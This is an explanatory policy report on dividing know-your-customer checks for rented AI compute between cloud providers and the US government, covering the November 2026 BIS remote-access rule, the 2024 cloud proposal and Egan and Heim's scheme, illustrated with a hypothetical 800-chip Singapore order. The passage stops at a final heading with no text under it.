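# Who should verify cloud compute customers: dividing identity checks, risk assessment and reporting between providers and government

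## What has to happen between a customer's order and a government decision?

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is and, in fuller versions, what risk the customer poses. Banks have had this duty for decades to guard against money laundering. Researchers and US officials have since tried to extend it to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, usually cloud companies or data center operators. Much of what these providers rent out is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. A customer who rents enough chips can train or run a large AI model without owning any hardware.

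The motives for verifying cloud customers are safety and export control. On safety, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to be able to see who was building the most capable AI models. On export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By the mid-2020s a company with its headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. BIS responded with an interim final rule, in force since November 19, 2026 (the November 2026 rule). The rule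 is meant to keep companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Either aim requires someone to find out who the customer is, judge the risk, watch what happens and report the result. The law can give each of those jobs to the provider, an agency or a third party.

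### The banking model

A US bank begins with customer identification, collecting a new customer's details and checking them. This is part of a wider set of due diligence duties. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, lists the core ones: identifying and verifying the customer, doing the same for its beneficial owners, understanding the relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile, and monitoring the account. A beneficial owner is a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Banks must identify everyone who holds 25% or more, plus one person who controls the company, though since February 2026 they no longer have to do this again for every new account. Customers who look riskier get enhanced due diligence, which means more questions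 and closer monitoring. A bank that suspects crime files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

The early years of this system show the risk of leaving reporting rules unenforced. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that few institutions complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. They also cite an estimate that financial crime compliance of all kinds, not only customer checks, cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

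### One order

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 800 Nvidia H200 chips for three months. It buys through a reseller, a firm that sells other companies' cloud capacity, and the chips are in a data center in Malaysia. A fund that does not disclose its owners holds 40% of the Singapore company.

The 800-chip order is just over the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The rule adds up total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance used in US export rules, across all the chips in a group. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold is 12,000,000, which TechCrunch equated to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By that conversion, 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.8 million.

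The size of an order does not trigger any requirement by itself, though. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the license requirement for data centers applies when the computing power goes to or for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a US arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5, which includes China). If the Singapore company answers only to founders in Singapore, this requirement does not apply. If the fund controls the company in practice and the fund's own parent is in Shanghai, the same order needs a license, even though the order form would look identical. Shipping the chips to Malaysia also generally requires a license under a separate part of the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

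### The chain of tasks

| Task | In the Singapore order | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity details | Company name, registration number, directors, means of payment | Reseller, data center operator or a specialist checking firm |
| Verify them | Compare the details with Singapore's company register and the directors' identity papers | The same firms, or a government agency with access to the records |
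| Find the beneficial owners | Learn who stands behind the 40% fund | Private firms by asking; a government by compelling an answer or using intelligence |
| Assess risk | Decide whether an opaque fund calls for refusal, closer watching, a report or a license application | Operator, reseller, agency, or a firm that sells risk ratings |
| Approve or refuse | Sign, decline, or wait for a license | Operator or reseller, unless the law reserves the decision to an agency |
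| Monitor use | Count chip-hours and compare them with the stated purpose | Operator for the hardware, reseller for the individual account |
| Report | Send the agency whatever meets its criteria | Operator, reseller or the supplier of the chips |
| Analyze reports | Set this order beside others with the same fund behind them | Agency, or a body that pools several providers' data |
| Act | Deny a license, order the account closed, impose a penalty | Agency decides; operator cuts off access |
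| Keep records | Preserve the file for later investigators | Everyone who has done any of the above |

Collecting customer details is easy. Providers already hold names, addresses and payment data, and Egan and Heim expect that companies can readily supply ownership details too, because their banks ask for the same information. Identity verification, which checks that the customer is the person or company it claims to be, is harder but routine. A customer can pass this check while the risk it poses remains unknown.

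National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that FinCEN distinguishes between verifying an individual's identity and establishing that the individual owns the company. A bank may take the customer's word on ownership unless some fact casts doubt on it, so it could confirm that a named shareholder exists and holds a valid passport without checking whether she owns the shares. The 25% ownership threshold leaves another gap. An investor would need 62.5% of the fund to reach 25% of the Singapore company. If four investors each hold a quarter of the fund, each has 10% of the company, and the bank need not name any of them as an owner. Yet BIS wants to know where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it expects the chip supplier to keep records on whether the data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by restricted-country persons. A file that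 satisfies a bank examiner may therefore lack the ownership information BIS needs.

Risk assessment means judging whether a verified customer should be refused, watched, reported or licensed. Egan and Heim would count an unclear source of capital, internet addresses in a country of concern, or requests for far more compute than leading models typically need as possible signs of high risk. The Singapore company shows at least the first of these. In export control, such a sign is called a red flag, a fact about a transaction that obliges a company to inquire further before going ahead. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center raises a red flag if it cannot or will not tell its chip supplier enough about its customers. That standard is fairly demanding for the Malaysian operator, which may know the reseller well but know nothing about the Singapore company.

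Whoever signs the contract usually gives approval, but governments can reserve that decision for themselves. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make US IaaS providers identify foreign customers and report some AI training (the 2024 cloud proposal). Under it, the government could have used "special measures" to make a provider close an account or refuse to open one (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

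Once the chips are running, the operator has information that no agency can get on its own. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to work out how much compute a job has used. They do not think that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider can currently confirm what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Unlike a bank, which handles the money that the law is concerned with, a compute provider sees roughly how heavily its machines are being used and has to take the customer's word for much of the rest.

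What a provider must monitor depends on how the law defines its threshold. Egan and Heim proposed counting total operations, so a provider would have to keep a running tally and set an alert for customers approaching the limit. The November 2026 rule uses capacity instead. An order for 800 chips exceeds the threshold from the first day, while an order for 700 never does, however long it runs, unless the customer has other chips that count toward the same total.

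That exception matters because customers can split their orders. Bank customers learned to break up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring. The Singapore company could take 400 chips from the Malaysian operator and 400 from a competitor, and each operator would see about 6.4 million TPP. The November 2026 rule adds up capacity across linked data centers that share computing resources or workloads, but two competing operators may have no way to learn that they share a customer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, but note that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. An agency that receives reports from both operators could connect the orders if the reports identify the customer in the same way and 400 chips are enough to require a report.

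Reports are useful only if the recipient can act on them. Allison and Triolo doubted whether the data that providers collect would let policymakers work out which customers pose a risk. The agency does have resources that a provider lacks, including other providers' reports, classified intelligence and the power to compel answers. It also has an unusually good remedy, because an operator can shut off rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall exported chips. This is the main reason Egan and Heim preferred controls on the cloud to controls on hardware alone. But shutting off access works only while the order is being filled. If the Singapore company's order takes three months to fill and an analyst opens the report in the fourth, the government can only penalize someone or refuse the next order.

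Record keeping comes last in the table, but it starts with the first form the customer fills in. The records are mostly useful after the fact, and Heim and colleagues value them for tracing an incident back to a real person or company.

### Three basic designs

Under provider-run checks, the compute provider collects customers' details, assesses their risk, monitors their use and reports to a regulator, which analyzes the reports and decides what to do. Banks work this way, and the 2024 cloud proposal followed the same model. The advantage is that the provider already has the customer relationship and the usage data. However, every provider has to repeat the same checks, none can see a customer's orders with other providers, and a provider loses sales if it judges risk strictly.

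An approved-customer list moves the early tasks to government. The agency clears an entity in advance, and those who deal with it face fewer checks. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule includes a version of this for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates, an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, though it also abolished an earlier preapproval program for data centers. With a list, the Malaysian operator would look up one name. But the agency would have had to investigate the fund first, and a clearance given in January does not show how the customer uses the chips in June.

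The remaining design is reliance, a legal permission for one company to use another's customer check in place of its own. Lawmakers can pair it with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from penalties if it has followed specified steps. The operator could then accept the reseller's or a bank's file on the Singapore company. In November 2026, FinCEN took a small step in this direction by proposing to let banks obtain ownership information from third parties as long as the customer certifies that it is accurate, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Reliance saves duplicate work, but it also spreads any error in the original check to everyone who relies on it, and a safe harbor gives them less reason to check again.

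These designs cover different stages of the process, so a government can use more than one. A list and a reliance rule both replace the initial checks, but neither provides monitoring. Provider-run checks include monitoring, but each provider has to resolve ownership questions by itself and may not have the power to do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already combines company checks with government approval in a neighboring industry, chip manufacturing. Foundries make chips that other companies design, and a designer can misstate a chip's performance to get a restricted product made. BIS concluded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that red flags and technical guidance had not fully solved this problem. Some customers misrepresented their chips, and contracts could bar a foundry from analyzing the design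 file that might have exposed them. The 2025 rule therefore required a license for certain advanced chips unless the foundry could use one of several routes. The designer could be on a BIS list of approved designers, or a packaging and testing company on a separate BIS list could serve as a trusted source for the chip's technical parameters. A designer could also qualify if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of partner countries, had no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country, and agreed to give the foundry information that the foundry then had to report to BIS. This last route was provisional. From April 13, 2026, the designer also had to have applied to join the approved list, and its provisional status expired 180 days after it applied.

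Confidentiality stops a foundry from inspecting a chip design much as it stops a compute provider from inspecting a workload. But a foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and can find out a chip's transistor count, and BIS built the foundry rule around those two facts because they are hard to fake. Nothing about a rented chip reveals who owns the customer. The foundry rule also puts companies that are not on its list at a disadvantage. Holland & Knight warns that, since the November 2026 changes, chip designers from Israel and other countries outside the favored groups face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

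For the Singapore order, a combined approach might accept the reseller's check of the company's identity and require the Malaysian operator to count and report chip-hours. BIS would review the fund and could withhold approval until it had the names of the fund's owners.

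## What do US rules already require of providers, exporters and agencies?

US law now divides the work of checking customers according to where the chips are. When a data center is abroad, the November 2026 rule requires the chip supplier and the data center operator to find out who is renting, and BIS decides the sensitive cases. No comparable duty applies to data centers inside the United States. The 2024 cloud proposal would have created one, but BIS does not appear to have finalized it.

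### The 2024 cloud proposal

BIS based the proposal on two executive orders. In January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to make US IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The concern was that foreign hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and disappear before investigators caught up. In October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required Commerce to make the same providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Both orders rely on the president's emergency economic powers, which cover dealings with foreigners generally, so BIS would not have had to argue that renting out a server counts as exporting it.

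The proposal would mainly have required each provider to write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. The provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and identify any beneficial owners. It would also have needed a plan for customers it could not verify. Although the duty concerned only foreigners, a provider would have had to ask every customer enough questions to learn who was foreign. Each year it would have had to certify to Commerce that it had reviewed the program and kept it up to date. A provider with an approved program for deterring abuse could have won an exemption.

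Under the AI provisions, a provider would report to Commerce within 15 days of a qualifying transaction, or of learning about one. The report would identify the customer and describe the training run, including details such as the estimated number of operations and the expected dates. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the Singapore company had rented its 800 H200s from a US provider and run them at full capacity for three months, it could have performed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of that threshold. The provider would have had to identify the company but, at that threshold, would not have had to report the training run.

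On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the customer identification part of BIS's proposed rule kept its legal basis. BIS could still finalize that part, and a new executive order could restore the reporting requirement.

It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the text, but nothing like it seems to be in force. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. A voluntary channel would be much less necessary if a mandatory one existed. US providers must still obey sanctions law, but they have no general federal duty to verify who their foreign customers are.

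### The license trigger

The November 2026 rule regulates cloud customers indirectly, through controls on hardware. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they are bound for a data center that gives restricted-country companies more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. The requirement also covers servers containing the chips, as well as related software and technology. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to check. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

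BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and multiplying the result by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 or H200 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (2 × 989.5 × 8). BIS did not say how many chips exceed its threshold, but National Law Review calculated that 758 H100s or H200s do, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five racks of 72 B200s each. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license.

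At 15,832 each, the Singapore company's 800 chips total 12,665,600, slightly less than the rounded conversion gave. An order of 757 chips, only 43 fewer, would total 11,984,824. That is below the threshold, so the data center control would not apply, whoever owned the company.

It is less clear which customers' chips an operator must add together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that all companies within the rule's scope receive. On that reading, five unrelated Chinese firms each renting 160 chips from one data center would together exceed the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track compute for each customer group, which would leave each of the five firms well below the threshold. To be safe, an operator would have to track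 both totals.

The rule also covers compute supplied "for" a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight cites BIS's explanation that this includes renting to an outside customer that trains models for such a company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The Singapore company could therefore bring its supplier under the rule by training a model for a client in Shenzhen, even if its founders, directors and shareholders all live in Singapore. The client would not appear in its ownership records, so the operator would have to ask about the company's business.

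### The chip supplier's duty to ask

BIS made foreign data centers' supply of chips depend on KYC checks rather than ordering the data centers to run them. In a note to the new rule, BIS expects an exporter to get information from the data center about its KYC process and be able to give it to the agency. This information includes what the data center knows about its customers' owners, because BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs, according to National Law Review.

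When a data center raises a red flag by not answering a supplier's questions, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The supplier can rebut this presumption, but only before shipping, so in practice it would have to get the missing answers, apply for a license or give up the sale. Data centers usually benefit from collecting little information about their customers, but doing so now makes them less attractive buyers for Nvidia or a server maker.

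The rule is weaker on the quality of the information suppliers must collect. BIS expects "sufficient" information, but the law firms' accounts mention no required documents, ownership percentage or test of whether the data center verified what it was told, so two suppliers could ask the same operator for quite different files. Suppliers must also ask about any ownership or control by restricted-country persons, whereas the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese fund's 40% stake in the Singapore company would be reportable in the supplier's inquiry, but would not necessarily settle whether a license is required. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership.

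The duty continues after delivery. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell recipients that they must follow BIS's KYC guidance and that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorization. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the party making the change must get the license. If the Malaysian operator signs a large restricted-country customer two years after the chips arrive, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including operators that had no part in importing it, and that foreign data centers run by US companies get no exception.

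Under the usual *de minimis* rules, a product assembled abroad can be exempt from US export controls if American content is a small enough share of its value. But a seller that knows of a prohibited data center use cannot rely on this exemption.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," the software that retailers and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and systems that generate new text, images or code do not qualify. According to Katten, the supplier must also file a report with BIS naming the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the diligence performed.

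The operator will struggle to confirm exclusive use because the same chips can run a recommender in the afternoon and a chatbot at night. Heim and colleagues doubted that a provider could check this kind of detail. BIS would then be relying on the customer's word at third hand.

The rule also seems inconsistent about recommender systems. According to Katten, one passage exempts them from licensing, while the preamble allows operators serving them to continue for 90 days and then requires a license. Katten recommends that companies confirm the exception is available before relying on it.

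### Five countries and a monthly report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if a data center has no Chinese customers. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower export control status and other penalties. That gives Malaysia's government a reason to care who its data centers' customers are, although the rule does not require it to check them.

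No license is needed when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier instead sends BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its classification, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

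From a report like this, BIS would learn that an American cloud company had received 5,000 chips in Johor. It would not clearly learn who rented them unless it counts renters as "additional end users," and none of the listed fields covers how much compute a renter used. The American company is exempt only from the destination license. The data center control still applies if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a restricted-country company.

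BIS still presumes denial of licenses for direct sales to companies from restricted countries. Katten notes a limited exception that allows case-by-case review for lower-performance chips bound for China or Macau. BIS created it in a January 2026 licensing rule that includes KYC conditions, so some buyers inside China may also have to vet their remote users.

### Services that already exist

Data centers that were already supplying restricted-country companies above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, which falls on February 17, 2027. Applying by then is apparently not enough. Data centers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions," and WilmerHale finds it unclear which existing prohibition the license would lift. The threat may be more practical than legal, since an operator that cannot buy the next generation of chips will eventually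 lose its customers.

BIS accepts comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so operators may have to decide whether to apply before they learn of any changes.

### What the rule leaves out

The largest gap in the license requirement is compute located in the United States. The requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review concludes that it does not reach compute rented from an American facility. A provider renting 5,000 chips in Johor to a Shanghai company would need a license for them, but this rule would not require one for the same chips in Virginia. The 2024 cloud proposal would have narrowed the gap by at least requiring US providers to identify their foreign customers.

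BIS may have reasons to treat the cases differently. American agencies can serve subpoenas and court orders on a data center in Virginia, and the government is more likely to notice a large Chinese customer there. But neither advantage replaces a duty to find out who the customer is.

The rule also does little for Egan and Heim's safety aim. A company from France or India can rent any amount of compute to train any model, and no one has to report it. The rule sets up nothing like the suspicious activity reports that banks file. BIS learns of a rental when someone applies for a license, claims the recommender exception or discloses a violation.

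### Can BIS regulate rented compute at all?

In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud or grid was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported that the agency still held this view in January 2026, and warned that cloud companies had built their compliance around it.

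The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most BIS controls, to let the agency license remote access and penalize violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. A Senate companion bill, *S. 3519* (2025), had gone to the Banking Committee in December 2025. In June 2026 the House sponsor, Mike Lawler, tried to attach the text to a larger bill through an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The act had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November, and it will lapse if this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

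The bill's supporters have somewhat weakened BIS's position by explaining why they wanted the bill. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, says current controls do not clearly cover rented compute, and it wanted the Senate to broaden the bill's definition of cloud services. BIS itself had argued for the legislation, WilmerHale reports, apparently on the premise that it needed the authority.

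BIS has a reasonable answer for at least part of the rule. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and a license for chips headed to a particular kind of data center fits that pattern. The regulations also define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, so by that definition an operator that turns its chips over to a Chinese customer has made a transfer even if the chips stay where they are. This argument is weak for an operator that bought its chips lawfully and has served the same customer all along, because its use has not changed. The 90-day license looks most vulnerable to a legal challenge, and the supplier's duty to ask about customers looks least vulnerable. If a court struck down only the part that regulates rentals, most of the KYC incentive would survive, but it would apply only when an operator needed more chips.

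Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a license for advanced chips supplied "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now says this always covered data centers where such a company was the purchaser or used more than half of the computing power, and it tells companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has to consider reporting itself for something BIS had seemed to allow.

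Unlike the new control, the older one has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold in BIS's account, only a test of majority use. Suppose a Malaysian data center has 1,000 H200s and rents 700 to a company with a Shanghai parent. Those 700 chips total 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the customer has 70% of the compute and the chips may have needed a license all along. Nvidia seems to have had a similar test in mind before the new rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the company told data center operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Checking whether an operator met that condition would require verifying the nationality of every large customer.

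### The Singapore order under the rule

The Malaysian operator has to order its 800 chips from a supplier outside Malaysia. Unless the operator has an American parent, the supplier needs a license simply because the chips are going to Malaysia, no matter who rents them. The supplier also has to ask about the operator's customers, and the operator has to ask the reseller the same questions because its own records don't cover the reseller's customers.

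The data center control still depends on the renter's ultimate parent and on whom the renter works for. If the parent is in Shanghai, 12,665,600 TPP is over the threshold and the supplier needs a license for that use too. If nobody can find out who is behind the fund, the supplier must resolve the presumption of knowledge before shipping.

The outcome changes if the chips are already running in Malaysia when the order arrives. No supplier is waiting to ship, so only the operator has to ask the question. The operator needs a license if it knows that the new use is restricted, and it is supposed to follow BIS's KYC guidance, but it loses the sale if its checks reveal a restricted use. The supplier will ask its questions at the next purchase, perhaps after the three-month rental has ended.

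| Task | Party that now bears it | How far the duty goes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and verify identity | Data center operator abroad | Indirect: its chip supplier must ask about its KYC checks |
| Find owners and ultimate parent | Operator, then chip supplier | Supplier must be able to show BIS the information |
| Assess risk | Supplier at the sale; operator when the use changes | Missing answers create a presumption of knowledge for the supplier |
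| Approve or refuse | BIS for licensed transactions; supplier and operator for the rest | License needed above 12,000,000 TPP for restricted-country companies, and for most chips sent to the five listed countries |
| Monitor use | Operator | Must notice when a restricted use begins |
| Report | Supplier | Monthly for US-headquartered recipients in the five countries; a filing for each use of the recommender exception |
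| Analyze reports | BIS | Receives data on chips and exceptions, with no routine reports on renters |
| Act | BIS | Can deny licenses, restrict future exports and notify individual companies that they need a license |
| Keep records | Supplier | Must keep information on the data center's customer checks |
| All of these tasks for a data center inside the United States | No party under a general KYC duty | The 2024 cloud proposal would have assigned the customer checks and AI training reports to the provider |

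## Should the provider or the government judge whether a customer is a risk?

For data centers abroad, the November 2026 rule leaves much of this judgment to the operator and its chip supplier. Egan and Heim proposed a different division in 2023, in which the government would describe in advance what makes a customer risky and providers would check their own customers against that description.

### Egan and Heim's division

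Their scheme begins with a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would run full checks only on customers who reached it. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give a provider time to finish the checks, and the provider would cut off any customer who passed the threshold before the checks were complete.

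The checks go further than the usual account form. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the company's basic governing documents. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would ask what the compute was for and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. Then it would compare the customer with the government's "high-risk" profiles and report matches. The table below lists the factors Egan and Heim suggest, with the work each would probably require in the right-hand column.

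| Factor in the profile | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| The customer is on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies | Look up a name |
| The customer is on the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign parties that face license requirements | Look up a name |
| Export controls bar the customer from buying advanced chips | Look up a name or establish where the company and its parent have their headquarters |
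| The customer comes from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the body that sets anti-money-laundering standards (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in August 2023) | Look up a country |
| The customer or its beneficial owners are in a country of concern | Check addresses and registry papers |
| The customer, its owners or its board have significant ties to such a country | Decide which ties are significant |
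| Directors or senior managers have a current affiliation with a research institution from such a country | Ask, and search public sources |
| Internet addresses or large data flows lead to such a country | Read network logs |
| The source of the customer's money is unclear | Decide how much explanation is enough |
| The customer wants far more compute than leading models typically need | Compare the order with others |

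A provider has little to decide when it looks up a name, but it needs a lot of judgment to determine whether a customer has "significant ties" or "unclear" funding. Providers would therefore still make many of the difficult judgments, although the government would write the profiles.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, drawing on BIS, FinCEN and outside researchers. It would update the threshold and the profiles, and could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Because so few customers would be this large, Egan and Heim thought a government team could also run its own spot checks on companies that might be hiding their owners.

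A match would lead to a report but not necessarily to a refusal. The only licensing rule Heim and Egan wanted was for above-threshold compute going to companies on the Entity List. In their comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), they argued against banning whole countries for the time being. They thought a ban would push customers toward other countries' clouds, and that the government could impose one quickly if the reports justified it. BIS has since chosen a broader test, based on the location of the customer's headquarters.

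### What each side can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to providers by how easily a customer could falsify it, using providers' privacy policies and interviews.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
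| Billing data | Hardware ordered, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Data on each machine | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The workload itself | Code, training data, settings | No, and they usually cannot look | Providers cannot check it at present without seeing the customer's code or data |

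Providers therefore know a lot about how much compute a customer uses but less about who the customer is. That suits Egan and Heim's safety aim quite well, because finding out who trains the largest models depends mostly on how much compute they use, but it suits export control badly, because licensing depends on the customer's ultimate parent, which the customer can misstate.

Providers also learn about customers by selling to them. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, so a salesperson would probably have talked to the Singapore company about what it needed. The provider also knows which chips the customer wants and how it wants them connected, and a request for tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them suggests large-scale training.

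Technical data can make that guess more accurate. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy using data from individual machines. The test was easier than it would be in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake goes to a regulator.

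The 2024 cloud proposal would have required much more than counting and classifying. It would have made providers determine whether a customer might be training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. Providers cannot tell this from billing records, and Allison and Triolo expected them to have to rely on customers' own descriptions of their safety tests and past security breaches.

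The government can sometimes answer the ownership question from intelligence or unpublished lists of suspects. It could also see patterns that no single provider can. Heim and Egan wanted Commerce to collect figures every six months on the amount of compute rented by customers in each region, including customers below the threshold. A sharp rise in small Chinese orders might mean that developers were splitting up large training runs, or that they were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training.

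Officials lack a sense of what a normal order looks like. A cloud salesperson could probably say whether 800 chips for three months is plausible for a young company building a translation model, but an official who sees only unusual cases might not be able to. Egan and Heim worried about this gap in expertise, partly because it could leave the regulator dependent on the companies it regulates.

Providers can share information with the government more easily than the government can share it with them. A provider can send its billing records and ownership file in an afternoon. An agency often cannot explain why it suspects a fund without exposing a source, and if it gives every provider the fund's name, the fund may find out. This is a good reason to let the government make the final judgment about ownership, even if providers do all the earlier checks.

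### What each side stands to lose

At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the Singapore order would be worth about $8.6 million. The operator earns that money only if it judges the customer acceptable, and if it judges wrongly, most of the harm falls on other people. Companies already vet big customers, but mainly to make sure they get paid. Heim and Egan pointed out that some companies follow only the letter of the law, and that directors' duties to shareholders encourage this.

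The conflict of interest is worse when the provider has a stake in the customer. Some AI developers run their own data centers, and others have close financial ties to a cloud company, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon when Heim and colleagues wrote. The provider and the customer then both profit from rapid AI development and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licenses for providers. A government assessment would also help, but officials would still rely on usage data from the company under review.

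Heavy penalties push providers toward the opposite mistake of refusing good customers. The 2024 proposal carried significant civil and criminal penalties, according to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick. If the law punishes a provider for accepting a bad customer but never for refusing a good one, the safest policy is to refuse anyone doubtful. Small customers would probably suffer most, because a careful investigation can cost more than a small contract earns. The Singapore company might lose its order because its investor values privacy, and nobody would have to explain the refusal.

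Officials earn nothing from the sale, so they have less reason than providers to overlook a problem. They also lose little by taking their time, though. An official can expect blame for approving a customer that turns out to work for a foreign military, but probably not for leaving the file open for two months.

The government can also go too far. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the 2024 proposal would have let Commerce restrict cloud transactions with particular people or entire jurisdictions. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) argued that the proposed rules risked exceeding the authority Congress had granted. Allison and Triolo expected even friendly governments to be wary if Washington could cut off their companies without explaining how it reached its decisions.

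### Fixed rules, judgment and licenses

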